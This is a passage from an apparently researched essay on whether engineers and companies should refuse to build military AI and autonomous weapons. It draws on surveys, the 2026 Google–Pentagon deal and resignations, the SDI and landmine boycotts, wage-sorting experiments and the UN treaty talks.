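A few months later, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, found much less opposition among AI professionals. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, asking how they generally felt about working on an AI project with Defense Department funding. Of the 160 who responded (4 percent), fewer than a quarter felt negative, 38 percent felt positive and nearly 40 percent were neutral. The researchers warn that those who ignored the email may think differently.

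These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues asked specifically about autonomous weapons, while Aiken and colleagues asked about military funding of any kind, which could include translation software or disaster relief. When Aiken's team described specific projects, people were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. The samples also differ. Just over half of Aiken's respondents had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts, and people with that experience tended to be more positive.

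A weapons firm can therefore influence the answer by how it describes the job. An advertisement for "perception software for defence" is close to Aiken's question. An engineer may accept the job and find out only later that the software chooses targets.

Disapproving of a project is also much easier than leaving over it. Even if everyone in the 31 percent were also in the 58 percent, nearly half of the strong opponents would neither resign nor threaten to. The 31 percent also combines people who would resign with people who would only threaten to, and a manager calculating a threshold needs to know how many are in each group.

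### The Google letter of 2026

In April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its family of AI models, on classified networks for all lawful purposes. On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* counted more than 580 signatories, including over twenty directors and vice-presidents. The signatories argued that Google could not see how anyone used its models on a network cut off from the internet, so it could not prevent their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

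Google signed the deal anyway. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the terms bar the Pentagon from using the models for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but do not let Google veto lawful government decisions.

In 2018 a petition with more than 3,000 signatures and several resignations helped persuade Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why staff had less influence this time. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position, and that managers hoped AI might replace engineers. After Maven, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher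 said that many colleagues did not know about the deal.

A firm that is already cutting staff loses less when someone resigns, and an employee who expects trouble finding another job is less likely to carry out a threat to quit. Closing the mailing lists made it harder for employees to learn how many others would join them. The contract had also become riskier to refuse. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had not, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products.

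Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He resigned in June, after Google had signed it, when his departure could no longer threaten it. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October.

By a rough calculation, this falls far short of the survey answers. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed an earlier letter against military contracts. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* put them at around 5 percent of the workforce, which implies about 4,000 people. If 31 percent of the workforce had resigned or threatened to, that would have been about 1,240 people. About two-fifths of the 2026 signatories worked at DeepMind, according to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's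 Classified AI Access*, or roughly 225 people. The press has named three who resigned.

The gap is too large to treat the 31 percent as a forecast of resignations, though the comparison is unfair to the researchers in some ways. Google had sold a general-purpose model under a contract that discourages its use in lethal autonomous weapons, but it had not decided to build such weapons. The models are also too large and slow to run on a drone. Some people may also have left without telling a journalist.

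A union could help employees act together, because members who vote on joint action don't have to guess what their colleagues will do. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* says that British DeepMind staff voted for a union in April 2026 and want the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. But Google said that two unions had asked for recognition and that no vote had taken place, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership*.

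### The Star Wars pledge

American scientists had tried refusal on a much larger scale in 1985 and 1986, against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's plan for a space-based shield against nuclear missiles, which the press called Star Wars. Scientists who signed a pledge promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and urged others to do the same, according to the text that the American Physical Society (APS) reprints.

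After a year the organisers had 6,500 signatures, 3,700 from university faculty and 2,800 from graduate students. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty at the country's top twenty physics departments. Few refusals have involved so large a share of the people whose skills a weapons programme wanted.

The pledge still did not leave the programme short of researchers. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that the SDI office had received 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals in early 1986 and could afford to fund only a tenth of them. On those figures, it could have lost about 2,700 proposals and still funded as many. The office's chief scientist added that most signatories worked in fields the programme did not need. He had an interest in playing the protest down, but Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who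 spoke for the pledge, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

The office may still have had to fund worse proposals than it would have without the pledge. If the best physicists stayed away, the 300 or so winners came from a weaker field, and the number of proposals would not show this.

Congress did cut SDI's funding for the 1987 budget year, from the $4.8 billion requested to $3.5 billion. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* links the cuts to doubts about the technology and to anger over the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 Antiballistic Missile Treaty. The signatories had hoped to influence Congress, so the pledge may have contributed to those doubts, but that is a different effect from depriving the programme of staff.

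The historian Sarah Bridger, who wrote a book on scientists and Cold War weapons, thinks the SDI boycott changed physics more than it changed policy. In a review of the book, *Wolfe on Bridger, 'Scientists at War'*, Wolfe (2015) writes that the boycott did not stop the Pentagon from investing billions but did heal old divisions among physicists. During the Vietnam War, younger radicals had clashed with older colleagues who advised the government, and opposing SDI united them.

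Only 15 percent of signatories cited a moral objection to weapons research, and about two in five objected mainly because they thought the project was technically misconceived. Most were probably still willing to work on weapons they expected to function. An engineer who hopes her refusal will help make skilled people scarce has reason to ask why the others are refusing, because those who think a drone module won't work may come back once it does.

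Bridger also suggests that refusals by eminent scientists had lost their force by the 1980s because military research had moved elsewhere. Protesters in the Vietnam years had pushed it off some elite campuses, but it went to independent laboratories and to less prestigious universities with fewer scruples, such as Northeastern in Boston. The political scientist Hymans (2016), in his review *Scientists at War*, doubts that scientists at those universities cared less about ethics, and notes that Bridger did not study their papers as she had those of the elite. He suggests instead that professors had lost power inside their own institutions. Around 1970 committees of faculty and students at Princeton and MIT could set the conditions on which colleagues took Pentagon money, but by the 1980s administrators dealt with the government directly. Laura Nolan's account of Google after Maven is similar.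 In both cases there may have been as many objectors as before, but they no longer had a way to make their employer listen.

### Who takes the job, and at what price

Refusal also affects who remains. According to Wolfe, by the mid-1970s American defence laboratories had a younger, more conservative and more compliant workforce, partly because they had shed older staff to save money and partly because people with doubts about the work did not apply. If such sorting is common, a customer can fill every post and still have people who take less care.

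Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) tested this idea in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. It goes back to Adam Smith, who thought opera singers earned so much partly because the public looked down on their profession. The researchers asked people in Switzerland to rate industries from very moral to very immoral and compared the ratings with wages from 2010 to 2016. The researchers chose the first set of industries, which included weapons manufacture and tobacco, then had assistants who did not know the study's purpose choose a second set.

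In the first set, an industry that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid about 15 percent more per hour. In the second, the figure was 7 or 9 percent, depending on who rated the industries. These estimates adjust for age, experience, managerial duties and several other differences, but industries rated more immoral may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as job security.

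To isolate the moral element, they set up small labour markets in a laboratory with 240 participants. Six people at a time named the wage for which they would advise a client choosing among ten options. In the neutral markets they had to recommend a good option. In the others they had to recommend the only bad one, which cost the client money and took malaria treatments away from children. Everyone had first played a game in which they could profit by lying at someone else's expense.

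In the markets for harmful advice, people who had lied offered their labour 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the others. Wages averaged 2.58 Swiss francs more than in the neutral markets, where they settled at about 2.90. Employers had set limits on what they would pay, so the harmful markets filled fewer than four jobs a round on average, while the neutral ones settled at six. Refusal raised wages and reduced the number of jobs filled, even though the refusers could see others earning high wages round after round.

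In the second experiment, with 354 participants, refusing could not reduce the harm, because every round had four jobs and computer players took them if the participants asked for too much money. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Anyone who took it could give up a little pay to move less money. A participant who cared only about results should therefore have taken the job and limited the damage, as a utilitarian would advise George to do.

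Participants who had not lied in the earlier game offered to do the harmful job 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the liars, and they asked for more money when they did. One participant left the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. The harmful work paid about half a franc more than neutral work, but all four jobs were filled every time.

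The first experiment resembles a weapons market with a limited budget, and the second resembles one in which the customer will pay whatever it takes. Scarcity slows the work only when the budget is limited. Otherwise the customer pays more, and the extra money goes to people with fewer scruples.

The results on care are mixed. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, participants who had not lied paid to reduce the harm or increase the benefit in 40 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for those who had lied. This supports the worry that when conscientious engineers refuse, careless ones are left to do the work. But people in the harmful job paid about twice as often as people in the beneficial one, 34 percent against 17 percent, which the researchers had not expected. Higher pay may explain part of the difference, and some people may have wanted to make up for taking the harmful job.

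The participants were mainly students in Zurich playing for a few francs, so the percentages don't carry over to drones. The direction of the sorting is still a problem for the engineer with the traffic-camera detector. If she and others like her refuse, the army may have to raise its offer, and the people most likely to accept are those who mind the work least. She cannot count on them to test the module against tractors as thoroughly as she would have, though some may.

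## The view that refusal builds a stigma and a norm

If the army replaces the engineer the next day with somebody equally skilled and careful, her refusal removes no capability and causes no delay. Some people would still want her to refuse publicly because of what others learn from it. Her colleagues find out that somebody they respect thinks the work is shameful. Those who already had doubts can refuse more easily, since they no longer have to go first. And if she explains herself clearly, diplomats can use her reason, because "no machine should choose whom to attack" is close to the core of a ban.

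People who argue this way hope refusal will create a stigma, which is shared disapproval that discourages building, selling, funding or using a weapon. A stigma can become a norm, a standard of conduct that actors expect one another to follow, whether or not it is law.

Whether one firm's refusal spreads can depend on a small difference in how other firms respond. In a hypothetical case, ten firms can build a targeting module. One will refuse whatever the others do, one will refuse if at least one other firm has, one if at least two have, and so on up to a firm that waits for all nine others. The first refusal brings in the rest one by one, and the army has no supplier. If the firm that waits for two refusals waited for three instead, only two firms would refuse, and the army would still have eight to choose from. The first firm would act the same way in both cases and could not know in advance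 which outcome would follow.

Several steps separate one refusal from a law, and each would leave its own evidence. The refuser has to give a reason that others could adopt, so declining because the deadline is too short doesn't count. Peers then have to imitate the refusal. The best evidence of this is a firm that cites the earlier refusal and gives up real income, since a firm with no such income loses nothing by joining in. Investors or buyers have to make the work expensive, which would show up as lost customers or higher financing costs. Governments have to change their policy after the refusals, for reasons connected with them, and in a way they would not have done otherwise. Finally, states have to write the standard into a treaty. The countries that make the weapon may not join, so the test is whether they still change their behavior.

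### Landmines made from ordinary parts

The antipersonnel landmine is a good precedent for testing this view because it also contained civilian parts. Human Rights Watch, in *Exposing the Source* (1997), identified 47 American companies that had helped make the mines, their components or the systems that scatter them. No single firm made a whole mine. The Pentagon usually hired one large contractor, which bought parts from many others, and government-owned plants often did the final assembly. Some parts were tiny electronic components of a kind also used in pagers and refrigerators.

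Human Rights Watch wrote to each company, warned that a coalition of campaigners would stigmatise mine producers by name, and asked it to renounce any future part in mine production. Seventeen agreed, seventeen declined in writing and thirteen did not reply in writing.

The electronics firm Motorola went first. In a film shot in 1995, a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia unscrewed the cap of a Chinese-made mine and revealed a Motorola chip. The company investigated its exports, and an internal audit later confirmed that its parts were in American mines too. In July 1996 it promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its plants a forty-page compliance manual.

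Other firms clearly copied Motorola. Several repeated its wording almost exactly, one company president endorsed "the new Motorola policy", and another said his firm would take the same position. But Human Rights Watch had approached each of them separately and threatened to publish their names, so its campaign deserves part of the credit. Raytheon, a large arms maker, had read Motorola's statement and still declined to follow, explaining that it did not generally renounce lines of business.

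Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah, changed its position because of its owner. It first replied that it might supply mine components again in some circumstances. Its majority shareholder was the Norwegian government, which had banned mine production at home, and Norwegian journalists asked the government whether it would let an American subsidiary get round the ban. Within days Dyno Nobel said that it would never make such components again. This fits the argument's prediction of pressure from investors, although the investor here was a state that already opposed mine production.

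The firms that signed the pledge gave up very little. Human Rights Watch did not think any American company earned a significant share of its income from mines, and by the time it published its list, no factory in the country seemed to be making them. Multinational Monitor explained that stockpiles were full and the pledge covered only future production. Alliant Techsystems, which had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, declined to sign. A few small suppliers acted at once. Plastic Products, a Minnesota firm, told its customer that it would stop moulding mine parts and return the tooling, so the next supplier could have used the same moulds.

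American production of antipersonnel mines did stop. Human Rights Watch believed that nobody had made them in the United States since November 1996, and its *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* found the same in 2000. By then nineteen firms had renounced the business, and Quantic Industries had just become the twentieth. In 1997 Quantic had told campaigners that these were political decisions. General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant still had not renounced the business, but they weren't making antipersonnel mines either.

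The pledges therefore explain little of the halt. The last contracts, which replaced mines that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War, ran out. In October 1994, nearly two years before Motorola's announcement, a Pentagon official told a congressman that the department planned to buy no antipersonnel mines through at least the 2004 budget year. Since no orders followed, other suppliers had no refused work to pick up, and we cannot use this case to estimate the replacement share.

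The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty can't have caused the halt either, because states signed it a year after it. The treaty prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The United States did not join. According to the Institute for Policy Studies, it first ignored the negotiations and then proposed five amendments that the other participants rejected.

American government policy explains more. Congress suspended exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, and President Clinton called for their eventual elimination in 1994. In January 1997 a senior Pentagon official said the department was doing no research on new ones and, citing the president's direction, said he foresaw no need for any. When the Army later bought 13,000 Volcano mines, it ordered a version that contained only antitank mines, partly because a law was due to suspend the use of antipersonnel mines for a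 year from February 1999. The government later nullified that suspension.

The best evidence for a norm is how the United States behaved while outside the landmine treaty. In 2001, when 139 countries had signed, American policy was still to join in 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives, according to Scoop's *U.S. Also Bears Responsibility, Landmines Crisis*. But the Pentagon's warehouses were full, which also gave it a reason not to make more mines. The restraint looked weaker by August 2005, when Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Moves Toward Making New Landmines* relayed a Human Rights Watch finding that the Pentagon was moving towards resuming production. Neither the companies' pledges nor the treaty had settled whether the United States would make mines again.

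The order of events also counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which firms refuse first and governments follow. Export controls and presidential speeches against mines came before Motorola's promise. Firms seem to have refused largely because campaigners and governments had already stigmatized the weapon, and their refusals then reinforced the stigma.

### Where the comparison with mines fails

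A mine can be taken apart on camera. Human Rights Watch traced many suppliers of mine components through invoices in lawsuit papers, including a delivery of 6,005 resistor networks to one factory in April 1990. An army that downloads an object detector leaves no invoice, and the developer may never hear about it.

Autonomy also isn't located in any one part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the weapon is no longer only the drone that delivers the force, but also the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Campaigners who wanted to shame the makers of such a system would have to decide whether to include the firm that supplied the mapping tool. They would also struggle to agree on a name for the system because, according to Just Security, people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and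 lethal autonomous weapons.

Even with mines, though, the boundary depended on how soldiers used them. A soldier can set off a Claymore mine by remote control when he sees the enemy, or attach a tripwire so that whoever walks into it sets it off. As the campaign for a ban grew, the Pentagon began to call the Claymore a "command-detonated munition" and stopped counting it as a landmine. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban any mine designed for use with a tripwire. Mohawk Electrical Systems, which made Claymores, said it had refused for about 35 years even to quote a price for other kinds of mine. The same dispute can arise over a drone that lets either a pilot or software pick the target, except that nobody can see from the outside which setting is in use.

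Armies also wanted mines less than they want autonomy, and a stigma can more easily end a weapon that generals consider dispensable. In 1996 fifteen retired American officers, including the Gulf War commander Norman Schwarzkopf, told Clinton in an open letter that antipersonnel mines were not essential. By contrast, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, contains a warning that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that humans remain in the loop for critical operational decisions. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous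 Warfare Command*, reported two months later that staff already had deadlines to meet.

### Google's promise and the robot makers' pledge

In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven and made the best-known corporate promise in AI, publishing principles that listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance under "applications we will not pursue". Amazon and Microsoft, the large competitors best placed to imitate Google, made no equivalent promise at the time.

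On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance from its AI principles. The South China Morning Post's *Google removes language on weapons from public AI principles* (2025) cited a former Google researcher's view that the change could affect the kind of work the company takes on. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, described the new wording as vague enough to permit military uses. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before.

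Google's promise not to work on weapons lasted under seven years. Because Google had made the promise alone, it didn't need anyone else's consent to withdraw it. The withdrawal made the 2026 classified contract easier to sign, because employees who opposed the deal could no longer point to a company rule against weapons work. The contract's wording on human oversight may preserve part of the old position.

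In October 2022, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree jointly promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' intended uses "when possible". Crowe (2022) reprinted the text in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*. People had posted videos of guns strapped to legged robots, including some of the companies' own models, and the companies worried that armed robots would make the public lose trust in the whole industry. They took care not to criticise the existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. They also asked policymakers to prohibit misuse, because they did not think their own commitment was enough.

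Unitree, a Chinese company whose robot dogs cost far less than Boston Dynamics' model, has become the test of that pledge. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back in joint exercises with Cambodia, and AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* noted that Unitree's brand name was clearly visible on it. A Chinese army propaganda film of April 2025 showed another Unitree model firing a rifle at a target. The company says it doesn't sell to the military, and it is unclear how the army got the robots.

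Procurement records suggest that Unitree's robots may reach weapons research through universities. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree signed the pledge, that it was buying the robots for "weapon science and technology". Unitree may not have seen those documents. Since March 2025, Chinese rules have also restricted what anyone may publish about the military, so the company might be unable to reveal a breach it found.

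The pledge did not stop other armies from using the robots either. US Marines fitted a Unitree dog with a rocket launcher for a test in November 2023. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that had not signed, sold robots to the US and allied governments, and arms manufacturers had mounted guns on its machines. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company was "not going to dictate" how government customers used them. Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, used Chinese army websites and social media to document robot dogs, and an armed variant known as robot wolves, in all the major ground formations facing India. Soldiers may be steering and aiming some of these machines, but the signers had promised to keep weapons off their robots even when a person was in control.

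Investors don't seem to have punished Unitree. State-affiliated funds joined its 2025 financing round, and it listed on the Shanghai stock exchange on 19 August 2026, as Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reported. The pressure it faced came from an American congressional committee, which called it a tool of Chinese military power and wanted officials to blacklist it. The lawmakers objected that China's army might benefit, and most would probably not object to an American robot doing the same job.

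### The treaty talks after November 2026

Decisions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons require consensus, so a single government can block them. Russia stalled the opening of the November 2026 review conference by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

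States instead settled on a two-year extension that commits them only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). An expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a legally binding instrument "is still open". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

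Many countries support a treaty, but those most likely to make the weapons don't. After the final expert session in September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained.

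Supporters could try to copy the mine treaty. In 1997 Clinton wanted to negotiate in the UN Conference on Disarmament, which was notoriously slow. Canada, Austria, Belgium and Norway sponsored a separate process and had a treaty by December. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could establish a norm in most of the world without including the principal makers, and supporters would have to hope that the norm still influenced them somewhat.

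Participants in the talks have given refusals little credit for any of this. The Red Cross based its case on the weapons' unpredictability, the UN human rights office on accountability, and Brazil's ambassador on the slow pace of diplomacy. Scientists do take part, but as campaigners. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2018 pledge, had staff at the conference urging states to act, and its founder, the physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks. The pledge may have helped the institute recruit supporters and gain a hearing, though that is hard to check.

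Varella (2026) connected a firm's refusal with the talks, but treated it as evidence that refusals are not enough. In *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, she reported on the experts' March session for the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. The session met days after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its ban on fully autonomous weapons, and she wrote that the dispute showed the need for binding international law. At the session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella saw the same attitude in Washington's hostility to companies that set limits.

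### When a refusal provokes the opposite rule

Her account suggests an objection. A ministry can tolerate a supplier that quietly turns down a job, but a public refusal looks like a private company vetoing government policy. Officials may respond with a rule that stops any supplier from setting such limits, in which case the stigma falls on the company that refused rather than the weapons.

When Anthropic would not accept an "any lawful use" clause, Hegseth labelled it a supply chain risk and appeared to threaten to bar the military's other suppliers from any commercial relations with it. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that this could be fatal to a company that depends on other firms for cloud storage and chips. In 1996 AAI, an arms contractor, told Human Rights Watch that it made no landmines and did not intend to,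 but asked not to be listed among the companies that had renounced them. The letter that Human Rights Watch quoted gave no reason, but a firm that depends on Pentagon contracts may not want its name on a list of refusers.

Other AI companies might have protected Anthropic by refusing too. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published in February 2026 before the deadline expired, argued that leading AI models were few enough for their makers to hold out together. By then Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its model in classified settings without restrictions. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the supply chain designation.

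In June Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster and told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days. The timing is weak evidence that this was part of a backlash against public refusal, though critics of refusal can read it that way. A Joint Staff spokesperson said Pentagon planners had been revising the targeting doctrine for years, and the demand for unrestricted use came before Anthropic's public stand. The government was probably heading this way already, and the dispute made it more explicit and perhaps more stubborn.

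Defenders of refusal can answer that the dispute brought the question to people who had never thought about it. More people downloaded Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out to amend a deal he admitted looked "opportunistic and sloppy". These are small signs that buyers and public opinion can reward a refuser. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) noted that the June memo also dealt with oversight of autonomous weapons and unlawful surveillance, the two issues Anthropic had fought over. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how he would limit the risks if a new directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Neither document credits Anthropic, and Trump's memo gives companies no right to set their own limits.

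Anthropic's reason for refusing may matter more to a future norm than the Pentagon's reaction does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, in *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, objected that this standard is too weak, because better technology could make such weapons acceptable under it. If other companies adopt his reason, their refusals will last only until the error rate falls far enough, and the engineers who object to letting a machine choose its victims at all will need a different standard.

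## The view that it is better to take part and set conditions

If the trouble with autonomous weapons is their error rate, as Amodei said, somebody has to lower it, and an engineer who worries about such errors seems well suited to the job. People who argue this way accept that refusal has effects, but they think those effects are bad because they expect the work to pass to engineers who care less about mistakes and the law. Some also fear that refusal weakens the only countries where people are free to refuse.

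Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril, argues bluntly for accuracy. Thubron (2025), in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, quotes him telling Fox News that there is "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if it lets a country say that no robot decides who dies. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* gives his favourite comparison, a landmine that can't tell a school bus from Russian armour.

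Comparing autonomous drones with landmines favors the companies that sell the drones, because a landmine cannot tell a bus from a tank. But the alternative is often a drone with a pilot, who can tell them apart, though not every time. Testing is needed to show whether the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes than the pilot.

Google's leaders apply this view to a whole company. After the classified deal in April 2026, Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, told staff that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies, according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026). The year before, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, had set the test that the benefits must "substantially outweigh the risks of harm", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis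 explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). TechSpot reported that at a staff meeting in January 2026 he defended supporting elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, which are very different from choosing targets.

Pentagon officials want AI companies to take part but reject their conditions, as they did with Anthropic's. The Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* gives a reason for this position. AI companies have compared their technology to nuclear weapons, and if the comparison is right, an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control it.

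### What an insider can change

An engineer who takes the job gets a say in how high the detector's confidence score must be before the drone attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drones come across 80 armoured vehicles and 20 tractors in a month. At a low threshold, they attack 72 of the armoured vehicles and 5 of the tractors. If she raises the threshold, they attack 56 armoured vehicles and 1 tractor, which spares 4 tractors but also 16 armoured vehicles.

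She can also insist on test flights over farmland, or make the drone record what the detector saw before each attack. If she had refused, she would have had no say in any of this. But her customer may want those 16 vehicles badly. Her manager can overrule her, and the army can change the threshold after delivery because it is only a number in a file. The good she does therefore depends at least as much on her authority as on her conscience.

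### Leaving or arguing

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this choice its usual names in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Loyalty makes some people stay and complain when they could easily leave. Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice. When the keenest parents move their children from a bad public school to a private one, the public school loses its loudest critics, and its officials may welcome that. The managers of a weapons firm might likewise welcome the departure of employees who object to its work.

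Employees can also speak out as they leave. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes how Sofia Liguori, who had joined to work on electricity grids, stopped working the day after the April deal and used up her sick leave and holiday. When she resigned in October, she sent her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human".

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compared the two strategies in a mathematical model of investors in polluting firms. Each firm can stay dirty or pay a fixed cost to become clean. The harm from a dirty firm is spread so thinly over the world that nobody notices their own share. Everyone knows the size of the harm and the cost. Investors differ in how much weight they give to other people's welfare when making decisions, and some give it none. Each investor owns a tiny stake in each of many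 firms.

Voice in this model means a binding shareholder vote. The economists use the example of the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have incinerated a toxic substance for $19 million. It released the substance into the Ohio River instead, at an estimated social cost of $350 million. If DuPont had paid for the incineration, an investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have lost 19 cents, and the rest of the world would have gained $331 million. Anyone who cares even slightly about strangers would vote to pay. If most investors are like that, they will vote to make the firm clean whenever the harm exceeds the cost of avoiding it.

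Exit means selling the shares of polluting firms. This lowers the share price and gives managers a reason to clean up, but investors who don't care about pollution buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall in price. If a fifth of investors sell, fewer than a fifth of firms become clean. If every firm faced DuPont's figures, nobody would sell unless some investors would give up 19 cents to bring others a gain of about $4.70. When most investors are purely selfish, however, they vote for pollution, and exit is the better strategy.

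Employees don't have a binding vote, so this isn't advice for them to stay at the firm and argue. Broccardo and colleagues explicitly leave out weaker forms of voice, such as workers' complaints. The Google letter was a complaint, and Pichai was free to ignore it. An employee who speaks up can also lose a promotion or her job, while the investor risks 19 cents.

The investors in the model also agree on how much harm the firm does, but Luckey and Liguori would disagree about whether a better drone does harm at all. The model also takes everyone on Earth into account, though the economists acknowledge that real people tend to give more weight to their own community. Shareholders who would pay to keep the Ohio River clean might therefore not pay to protect farmers in an enemy country.

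The model's conclusions about exit are easier to apply to engineers. A worker boycott would resemble a consumer boycott, with indifferent workers taking the dirty jobs at higher pay, much as in the Zurich wage experiments. It is more likely to succeed where skilled workers are hard to attract. If a single employer dominates the market and enough workers refuse, the employer does better to become clean and hire from everyone, and the refusers lose nothing. A defence ministry could be such an employer if it would rather change its plans than pay more.

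The economists also acknowledge that their model takes people's values as given. In practice, an exit campaign makes the news each time someone well known joins, and it can change minds in a way that a vote seldom does. A motivated minority may therefore achieve more by leaving publicly than by staying and being outvoted.

A supplier is in much the same position as an employee. It can bargain or threaten to walk away before it signs, but afterwards it has only the rights the contract gives it.

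### An attempt from inside Google

Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, tried to influence the company from inside before he resigned in June. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he writes that he expected Google not to care if 100 random research engineers quit, because a few stars drive the work. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

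Turner also wrote a 25-page set of contract terms that barred autonomous targeting without human control but allowed uses such as missile defence. Under the proposal, a review body would advise on military contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google's cloud business, which sells the contracts, would hold two of the body's seven seats. Management could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any such decision. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner never received an evaluation, and Google signed.

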